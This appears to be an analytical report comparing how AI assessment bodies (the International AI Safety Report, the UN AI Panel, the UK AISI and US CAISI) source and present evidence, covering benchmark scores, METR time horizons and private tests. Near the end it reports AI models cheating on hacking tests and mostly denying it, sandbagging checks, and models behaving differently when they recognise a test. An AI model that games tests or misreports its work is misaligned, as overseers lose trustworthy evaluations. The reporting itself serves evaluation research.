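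Showing drafts to developers is useful because a company can point out that the writers have misread one of its tests, and sometimes nobody else has the data to do so. But the company can also argue for gentler wording about its own models. Readers can't tell how often either happened, because the published procedures don't require the writers to answer each comment or to publish the exchange. The IPCC requires both, which let journalists reconstruct how the Himalayan glacier error survived review. Nobody outside the process could investigate the 2026 Report in the same way.

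### The asterisk

Both editions mark some references with an asterisk, in the reference list and beside the citation number in the text. In the 2026 edition, the asterisk marks an industry-affiliated reference, which Bengio and colleagues define as a paper published by a for-profit AI company, or one with more than half of its authors affiliated with such a company.

Of the first 115 references in the 2026 Report, 49 (43%) have an asterisk. This share is a misleading measure of how much the writers rely on companies, because the first 39 references belong to a table of example AI systems, and most of them lead to the companies that made those systems. Of these 39, 31 have an asterisk. Of the next 76, which mostly support statements in the text, 18 (24%) have one. The share probably varies a good deal from chapter to chapter.

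The writers don't apply the definition consistently. A paper by OpenAI researchers on training language models with human feedback (reference 63) has no asterisk, while a paper by Anthropic researchers on much the same technique (64) has one. Three other papers with mostly or entirely Google authors also lack asterisks: the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models (43); a paper on getting models to reason in steps (71); and the paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules (27). Marking all four unmarked papers would raise the count from 49 to 53.

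The writers cite all four from a journal or from the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference, but they cite the Anthropic paper as a preprint. They also cite a paper by Google researchers on image recognition (47) as a preprint and give it an asterisk, although it later appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. In these cases the mark seems to depend on which version of a paper the writers cited.

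The wording of the 2025 Report suggests an explanation. Bengio gave the asterisk to reports by for-profit AI companies and to preprints with at least 50% company authors. A conference paper is neither, so the same OpenAI paper correctly had no asterisk in 2025. The 2026 writers broadened the definition to "papers" but seem to have kept the old practice, perhaps because they carried over many references. They also dropped Bengio's warning that the classification relied on listed affiliations and was not exhaustive. With a broader definition and no such warning, the new note implies more complete marking than the old one did.

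There are mistakes in the other direction too. The paper on Octo, a system for controlling robots, has an asterisk in both editions, but most of its authors were at universities.

Under the 2025 wording, an asterisk meant that a company had an interest in the result and that no journal or conference had checked it. Under the 2026 wording, it should mean only that a company had an interest. Either definition would be reasonable, but a reader who trusts the 2026 note will assume that unmarked papers are independent, and some of them are not. This hardly matters for a paper on the design of the transformer, but it would matter a lot for a benchmark result if the authors worked for the company whose model ranked first.

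Even if applied consistently, the asterisk would leave some interests unmarked, because it depends on who employs the authors, not on who pays for the work. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI is a non-profit organisation, so its paper wouldn't get one. The executive summary of the 2026 Report has no reference numbers, so officials who read only the summary never see an asterisk.

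### Keeping up between editions

Both editions appeared about two months after their cut-off dates, which is quick for a document with so many contributors, but in the winter of 2024–25 important results still came out before publication. Bengio's chair's note on o3 also covers DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were lowering the cost of letting models reason for longer. Footnotes at some of the affected passages refer to the note, and Bengio asks readers to keep the newer results in mind when reading the risk assessments.

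The next additions were two Key Updates. The first, published in October 2025, covered advances in capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management, and came out in late November, days before the cut-off for the 2026 Report.

Apart from the chair's note, readers got no new evidence on capabilities until about ten months after the first cut-off. A Key Update also can't mark outdated findings in the report itself, as the footnotes did in January. Bengio could add those because the report had not come out yet. An official who opened a saved copy of the 2025 Report that November could not have told from it which findings were out of date.

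### The UN Panel's first report

The UN Panel worked even faster. Its members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report at the start of July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report has a section on this process, but it contains no criteria for sources, no cut-off date and no account of review by outside experts before publication. The Panel intends to consult outside experts more widely now that the report is out.

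Its members describe their evidence as the best available at the time of publication. The references include an Associated Press story dated 1 June 2026, so they were still adding sources about a month before publication. The members had full discretion over the content and reached what they call a broad consensus, which does not require any member to endorse every point.

The Panel's most useful statement about its evidence is a list of seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. For example, its members don't know whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, or how far AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. Governments can learn from the list where not to expect an answer, but not how good the evidence is for everything else in the report.

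The Panel's 386 references include many journal articles and preprints, but also news stories and blog posts, which the IPCC's rules would generally exclude. For example, the figure of 100 million ChatGPT users within two months comes from Reuters. The Panel does not mark company authorship in its references. It also cites the 2026 Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma and for the point that assurances about safety depend largely on developers' goodwill, so the two reports' agreement on these matters is partly repetition.

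The report shows small signs of haste. Its chart of benchmark scores has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May. References 345 and 346, which support a passage about AI and African languages in healthcare, have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one entry must contain an error. The passage may still be true, but checking references is one way to catch errors like the IPCC's about the Himalayan glaciers.

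The security blogger flyingpenguin makes the most specific criticism of the Panel's sourcing, in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. The blogger says that the Panel's claims about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, in a box on dangerous cyber capabilities, rest on three sources: a technical report and an announcement by Anthropic, and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's programme for the model. Yet some twenty pages earlier, the Panel itself warns that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods. The blogger also complains that the Panel ignored work by the security firm AISLE, which had used eight freely downloadable models to reproduce flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

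The complaint about the three sources is fair, but the blogger is wrong that the Panel's evidence stops on 7 April, since the Mozilla post dates from May. The AISLE reproduction counts against the idea that only a leading model can handle these flaws, and the Panel, which has a mandate to document scientific disagreement, should probably have mentioned it. Still, the work seems less decisive than the blogger suggests. A flaw is easier to find after somebody else has announced it, so the reproduction doesn't show that the weaker models would have found these flaws first.

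flyingpenguin proposes that no claim about capabilities should enter a UN assessment on the developer's word alone. Applied strictly, this would keep out important results at the time when governments most need to hear about them, because outsiders often have little access to a new model. A milder rule would let the Panel use such results if it named the developer as the source in the sentence itself, and reported any independent attempt to check them.

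Many readers can't check the references in their own language either. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page, the executive summary is available in all six official UN languages, but the full report is available only in English and French. The summary contains no references. Other critics have focused on the Panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves open how the Panel secures its independence. Ahmed (2026) reports the Panel's close ties to donors who financed AI companies in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

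The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has time to write better rules for its sources before its next annual report, which it plans for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Before then it can publish thematic briefs, which are shorter reports on urgent issues. The United Nations report suggests topics including the environment, child safety, how well governance measures work, and uses of AI in courts and financial markets. The list doesn't include testing the capabilities of AI models, but it is open-ended.

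The rules of the three bodies compare as follows:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sources without peer review** | Authors may use them after checking their quality, but not blogs or social media | Writers may use them; six indicators of quality in 2025, no such list in the 2026 introduction | Members use them, including news stories and blogs; no stated criteria |
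| **Cut-off date** | One for each report | 5 December 2024; "before December 2025" | None stated |
| **Mark for company sources** | None | Asterisk, with gaps | None |
| **Outside review before publication** | Two formal rounds; experts may nominate themselves | Government nominees, companies and civil society; also outside specialists in 2026 | None described |
| **Replies to reviewers** | Authors answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the answers | No requirement in the published procedures | None described |
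| **Final say** | Authors over the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line | The Chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| **New evidence after the cut-off** | Waits for the next assessment | Chair's note in January 2025; Key Updates in October and November 2025 | Thematic briefs planned |

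## How do benchmark scores become findings, and how well have the findings lasted?

Once a source has met a report's rules, the writers still have to turn its numbers into statements about what AI can do. In the 2026 Report they do most of this in section 1.2, a six-page account of current capabilities. Bengio and colleagues write there that leading systems match or beat human experts on standardised tests. They cite the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, and five benchmarks:

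| Benchmark | What it tests | Score given in the text | Who supplied the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Undergraduate exam questions, from chemistry to law | "over 90%" | A company source, according to its asterisk |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | "over 80%" | A company source for the text; Epoch AI for the chart |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | None, chart only | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath | Much harder mathematics | None, chart only | Epoch AI |
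| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real open-source software | None, chart only | Epoch AI |

Both percentages in the text come from industry-affiliated references. An earlier table cites the GPQA reference for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the table lists as an image generator. So a company's document about one model seems to be the evidence for a sentence about "leading models". The assessment doesn't state which of the charted scores Epoch AI measured and which it collected elsewhere.

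Few caveats appear beside the scores. The section specifies "standardised evaluations" and "well-defined" subjects, and its warnings about contaminated, outdated and narrow tests are in a box at the start and a passage at the end. Those warnings are about benchmarks in general, so an official can't learn from them whether contamination inflated the MMLU score, or which of the five tests is close to saturation.

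"Over 80%" gives only a lower bound, so it was still true in July 2026, when the UN Panel put the best GPQA Diamond score at around 95%. But the phrase became less informative as scores rose.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tries to express how much work a model can do in terms of human working time. An official can't tell this from a percentage on a science test. METR's measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite at least seven times in their first chapter.

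Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every attempt.

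The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. Failed attempts don't count, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks with no human timings, the researchers used their own estimates.

Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

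$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds, $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, and the researchers estimate $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The larger $\beta$ is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Since $\sigma(x)$ is 0.8 when $x = \ln 4$, the 80% horizon is $h / 4^{1/\beta}$. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

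They found that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate.

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, recalculated the horizons with failed human attempts included, which raised them by 28–47%. The people METR timed were also new to each task. In a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A half-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take only two to six minutes for someone who knows the project.

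The choice of tasks probably also makes the models look more capable than they are. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the concern that software can score every task automatically, and that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues partly checked for this by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

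### From 80% to "reliably"

METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. A forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, records both results: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These match the figures in section 1.2 of the 2026 Report. By the time the claim reached the report's opening list of key developments, it had changed a good deal:

| Where | The claim | What is missing |
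|---|---|---|
| METR's measurement | GPT-5 succeeds 80% of the time on METR tasks that take a skilled newcomer 25 minutes | |
| Section 1.2 | The most capable systems reach 80% success only on software tasks of 25 minutes | The model, the date, and the fact that the minutes are human time |
| Section 1.3 | AI systems complete well-specified tasks that take experts 30 minutes about 80% of the time | The model and the date |
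| Opening list | Agents "can now reliably complete" some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour | The success rate, the kind of task, and any reference |

The change from 25 to 30 minutes is minor and may reflect a newer model, since METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its list on 19 November 2025, shortly before the report's cut-off. Omitting the success rate is more serious, because most people wouldn't call a programmer reliable if they failed at one half-hour job in five. Bengio and colleagues also write in section 1.3 that 80% is probably too low for autonomous use in many professional settings.

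The fitted curve gives rough task lengths for stricter standards of "reliably". GPT-5's two horizons are 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of about 5.5, which makes $\beta$ about 0.8. The curve then gives a success rate of 78% on half-hour tasks. It reaches 95% only for tasks of just under four minutes, and 99% for tasks of about 30 seconds. These last two numbers are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Still, a minister who took "reliably" to mean 95% would overestimate the length of task that qualifies by a factor of about eight.

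The half-hour figure makes sense only as an 80% horizon, and the opening list doesn't identify it as one. The word "some" could make the sentence true without that explanation, since there are tasks that GPT-5 completes every time. But many of those tasks take a human about two hours, so this reading doesn't explain the choice of half an hour. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

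The opening list also reports a rise to half an hour, "up from under 10 minutes a year ago". This fits the seven-month trend, which would turn 9 minutes into about 30 over a year. The improvement may be smaller than the threefold increase suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The whole advance in the opening list falls within that 2-to-30-minute range. Bengio and colleagues couldn't have known this, because the analysis came out eight months after their report.

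They had everything they needed to write a better sentence, such as "On one set of well-specified software tasks, the best agents succeed about four times in five when the task would take a skilled newcomer half an hour." This is somewhat longer than the original, but an official could repeat it without misleading anyone.

### "Most experts agree"

The most quotable part of section 1.2 is Table 1.4, which consists of two short lists. Most experts agree, according to its headings, that AI systems can converse fluently in many languages, write and debug code for narrow tasks, create realistic images and short videos, solve exam-style mathematics and science problems, and contribute to research. Most experts also agree that they cannot

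- carry out multi-day projects independently;
- write text without false statements with very high reliability;
- do useful robotic work, such as housework;
- solve mathematics and science problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning;
- perform as well in languages with much less digital presence than English.

Bengio and colleagues give no reference for the phrase "most experts agree" and describe no poll behind it. Probably the writers agreed on the lists and the reviewers didn't object. That agreement carries some weight, since the contributors hold quite different views about AI. But "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and readers can't tell who the experts were or whether anybody asked them about each item separately.

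The next section handles expert opinion much better, because it shows what the question was, which groups answered it and how far apart they were. It cites a pilot study on whether AI progress might speed up so much that six years of advances would fit into two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave it 8%.

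"Most experts agree" also differs from a stated confidence level because IPCC authors must rate the evidence as well as the agreement. Experts can agree on thin evidence, and they could easily do so in a field where many of them read the same few benchmark papers. IPCC authors also rate each finding separately, whereas "most experts agree" covers all ten items in the table. Bengio and colleagues support the item about languages with several studies, including a test of models in 83 languages, but they don't define "novel insight" or cite any experiment that tests for it.

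The main text contains evidence against that item. About a page after the table, Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. They add that such advances often depend less on the model's power than on how researchers combine it with other software, which might reconcile this finding with the table. But an official who reads only the table would not know about the apparent conflict.

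### The programmers who were slower

Benchmarks measure what a model does alone, not whether it helps people work faster. In their discussion of capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that some studies found developers completed certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI assistants. Two of the three references for this have asterisks. Three pages later, under a heading that calls the evidence inconclusive, they report a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed it made them more productive.

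The second study, by METR, was a randomised trial, but the writers don't mention this. They introduce the result as "one recent study" after "many studies" that found benefits. This encourages readers to count studies, although their design matters more. If developers choose when to use AI, they may use it on the jobs where it helps most, or the keenest users may already be the fastest programmers. Random assignment rules out both explanations for an apparent benefit. The programmers' mistaken belief is just as important, because it casts doubt on any survey in which people estimate their own gains.

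Bengio and colleagues were right to include the trial beside the favourable studies and to acknowledge the conflict in the heading. But one trial of experienced programmers on complex tasks doesn't refute the other studies, which covered different people and different work. Bengio and colleagues also mistakenly cite the trial (reference 129) earlier in the section, among the sources for productivity gains in customer service, consulting and professional writing. They may have meant it to support their remark that effects vary between groups of workers, but the trial found that programmers got slower.

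METR has since published two relevant results. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But everyone had an AI model, so the pilot can't show whether either group would have been slower without one. In the other result, a heavily redacted study from earlier that month, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

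Neither result repeats the trial with current models, so neither shows how the 19% figure has changed. That figure was measured with tools that are now at least a year old, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about AI in late 2026. The UN Panel and the next International AI Safety Report will need a new randomised comparison of working with and without AI.

### Multi-day projects

Of the five things that AI supposedly could not do, multi-day projects are the easiest to check against METR's later measurements:

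| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had almost run out of hard enough tasks. In January, METR (2026) had already written that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and in May it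 warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information. If this is a 50% horizon, like METR's other headline numbers, the model completes about half of the software tasks that would take a person five working days.

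So the item in Table 1.4 is no longer true of software tasks with a clear measure of success. Whether it is still true of "projects" depends on what counts as a project. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was in the 2026 Report's writing group, said he was not surprised.

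Epoch AI has found much the same with its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models some of the organisation's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to staff. The best two models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models in November, and none met the standard for an employee. Even so, this is a large change from an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, another of the 2026 Report's writers, in which AI failed at every task he tried to hand over.

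A reasonable update of the table would separate two kinds of work. AI systems can often complete multi-day software tasks if a computer can check the result, but they still can't be trusted with open-ended projects that require judging what is worth doing. Bengio and colleagues could have drawn this distinction in February, since they observe in section 1.3 that METR's tasks lack many of the complications of real work.

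### Mathematics that needs novel insight

The claim about mathematics has lasted less well. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the result in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities calculated from an $n \times n$ grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. Computing the determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. Valiant conjectured that no fixed power of $n$ is enough for the permanent.

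Anthropic's model proved that the permanent needs at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ operations, where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". This bound eventually exceeds any power $n^k = \exp(k \log n)$, because $\log^{4/3} n$ grows faster than $\log n$. OpenAI's bound has $5/4$ in place of $4/3$, which is slightly weaker but leads to the same conclusion. Both companies also released versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

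People would readily call either proof insightful if a human had written it. One could argue that neither took novel insight, because both end with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book. But he describes the steps before it as highly nontrivial, and neither model followed Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that human mathematicians had built to attack a version of this question. The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) quotes Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge as judging that the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

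There were earlier counterexamples too. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof for weeks. In a talk abstract that appears in Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), she identifies its innovation as a new way of constructing a code. In November, three computer scientists published a faster method for a classic network problem and wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

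Table 1.4 was therefore wrong about mathematics within eight months. The table listed things that AI "cannot" do, and a single success is enough to refute such a claim, even though the models surely fail at many hard problems. Statements that AI can do something are almost impossible to refute later, because models rarely lose abilities, but they may come to badly understate what is possible.

The experts' numerical forecasts for mathematics became outdated just as quickly. In section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues report that experts gave even odds of AI reaching 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By July 2026, according to the UN Panel, the best FrontierMath score was about 88%. The benchmark has easier and harder tiers, so the forecasts and the score may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast for 2030 looks some years too cautious. Because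 that forecast was a number, readers can see that it was wrong and by how much, which they can't do with a statement like "most experts agree".

### The arithmetic of ageing

If time horizons double every $d$ months, a figure that is $m$ months old is too low by a factor of $2^{m/d}$. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's latest results, about half the seven months in the 2026 Report, which makes a large difference:

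| Age of the figure | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times too low | 3.2 times too low |
| 14 months | 4 times too low | 15 times too low |
| 18 months | 6 times too low | 32 times too low |

A benchmark finding starts to age when the measurement is made, even if the report citing it comes out months later. METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, so the figure of "just over two hours" was six months old when the 2026 Report came out in February. On 19 December, too late for the report's cut-off, METR had published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 that was more than twice as long, so the report's figure was already out of date at publication.

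By November 2026 the GPT-5 measurement was 15 months old. Over that period, a seven-month doubling time would turn 2 hours 17 minutes into about 10 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time would turn it into about 41 hours, almost exactly a working week. This agreement is partly luck, because METR changed its tasks in between and estimates of long horizons are imprecise. But it suggests that a reader who updated the report's figure using the report's own growth rate would still have underestimated the time horizon by a factor of four.

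The same thing happened to the report's projections. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if the trend continued, AI systems could complete tasks of several hours with 80% success by 2027. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. AI systems had probably reached that point by November 2026.

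A growth rate is less sensitive to measurement error than a single model's horizon, but it can still become outdated if the rate changes. Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the slope of their trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together. ErnestScribbler confirms this, finding that plausible errors in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

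In the paper that Bengio and colleagues cited, Kwa and colleagues wrote that progress might have sped up since 2024. OpenAI's o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days instead of 207. At that rate, a figure is too low by a factor of eight after 14 months. In their passages on software tasks, Bengio and colleagues give only the seven-month figure. They could have given both, as the UN Panel did five months later with its range of four to seven months.

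METR deals with ageing by keeping its measurements on a web page that shows when it added each model. A printed report can't be updated that way, but it could give the model and the month next to the number, as in "GPT-5, measured in August 2025". An official who opened the report a year later would then know how old the figure was and could look up what METR had measured since.

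## What do government testing bodies count as evidence?

Government testing bodies choose or write their own tests and decide how much of the results to publish, whereas the international reports rely mostly on what others have published. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both treat their own measurements as the main evidence, and CAISI treats a developer's scores as claims to check. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it published its main evaluations under the old name.

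### Private tests and early access

A testing body can keep its questions secret, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The Chinese company Z.ai had rated the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model trailed even the older Opus 4.6, and by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, about 4 points below Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 42%, about 18 points below.

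One explanation is that GLM-5.2 had seen the public problems, or that Z.ai had tuned it for tests of that kind. Another is that it is worse at translating programs than at repairing them. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because they can't read PortBench's questions. CAISI could help by writing some new repair problems and keeping those private too.

There is also a practical limit to keeping test questions secret. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but sends its questions to American models over cloud services. A leak would therefore be more likely to help the American models, although there is no sign that one has happened.

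Early access lets a testing body examine a model before the public can use it, sometimes without the company's usual safeguards. Testing without safeguards helps measure what a model can do when nothing blocks its answers. But the result then describes a somewhat different product from the one on sale, so readers need to know which version the testers used. Testing just before release may also be too late for some dangers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while companies are still developing their models.

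Companies can withdraw this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. American testing also depends on agreements with companies, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing bodies that rely on a company's goodwill have a reason to be tactful when they report results.

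### Britain's two years of tests

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview on 18 December 2025, a few weeks after the 2026 Report's cut-off. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the overview's purpose as cutting through "hype and misinformation".

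AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Many of its findings depend on a comparison with people:

| Area | Test | Human comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | More than 280 open-ended questions | PhD holders or equivalent professionals scored 38% | 60% above the human score |
| Biology troubleshooting | Open-ended questions about failed experiments | Experts scored 44% | Almost 90% above the human score |
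| Hacking | Tasks at four levels of difficulty | Experience a person would need | Half of apprentice-level tasks |
| Software | Tasks of at least an hour | Experts' estimates of the time needed | Over 40% success |
| Copying itself to other computers | 11 simplified tasks | None | Over 60% success |

The first two results are easy to misread because they are relative percentages. A score 60% above 38% is about 61%, so the best model still missed roughly four biology questions in ten. A score 90% above 44% is about 84%. In the executive summary, AISI writes that systems are up to 90% better than experts at "providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments". But the models were answering written questions, and other language models marked their answers. AISI acknowledges it is still working on checking these automatic markers.

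AISI's human comparisons also have limits. Its "equivalent professionals" include people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about laboratory technique. The more of these people the group included, the easier it was to outscore, but AISI doesn't say how many there were. For the hacking and software tasks, experts estimated how long a person would take, whereas METR timed people doing most of its tasks.

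AISI has stronger evidence than question-and-answer tests for one biological danger. It compared non-experts who used AI models to write a protocol for recovering a virus with others who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The success rate rose by a smaller factor, which depends on how many people succeeded with only the internet. It could have risen from 20% to 54%, for example, or from 60% to 88%. AISI gives neither group's success rate, so a minister can't tell how common success was with or without AI.

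### What AISI's error bars cover

AISI normally gives each model ten attempts at each task and calculates a success rate for every task. The error bar on the average is the standard error

$$\text{SEM} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the task success rates and $n$ is the number of tasks. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks AISI might have chosen. Extra attempts at the same tasks therefore help only a little, and a small set of tasks gives a wide error bar. In July 2026, for example, AISI used a set of 70 hacking tasks of which only eight were at expert level. A model that always solved two of those eight and always failed the other six would score 25%, with a standard error of about 16 points.

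The formula leaves out the effect of the testers' own choices. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave one model, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 points. AISI therefore warns that it may be underestimating what models can do.

Models can also distort their own scores. AISI used an automatic monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, although a few models recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently. AISI accepts that the monitor could have missed subtler cases.

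Cheating can raise a model's score, because a scoring script that checks only for the right answer counts a cheat as a success. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most would not admit it when asked. Somebody therefore also has to read the records of the test, which outsiders rarely have.

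AISI doesn't publish the details of its most dangerous tests, which is reasonable because they might help an attacker. It also leaves out the names of models and companies, saying it wants to show trends and not compare developers. This is harder to justify because it hides which companies have weak safeguards. In one comparison, an expert took ten minutes to get around one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get around those of a system released six months later. Readers learn that safeguards can improve a lot, but not which company made either system.

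AISI's wording is also firmer in the summary than in the body of its report. AISI estimates how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete is doubling. In the body, it calls eight months an "estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, so progress could be faster. In the summary, it gives the doubling time as "roughly every eight months" and doesn't mention that this is an upper bound.

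### Naming models in 2026

AISI named the models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which makes its safeguards easy to remove. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, giving each model five attempts at the 70 hacking tasks. It also ran the models on a cyber range, a simulated company network where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

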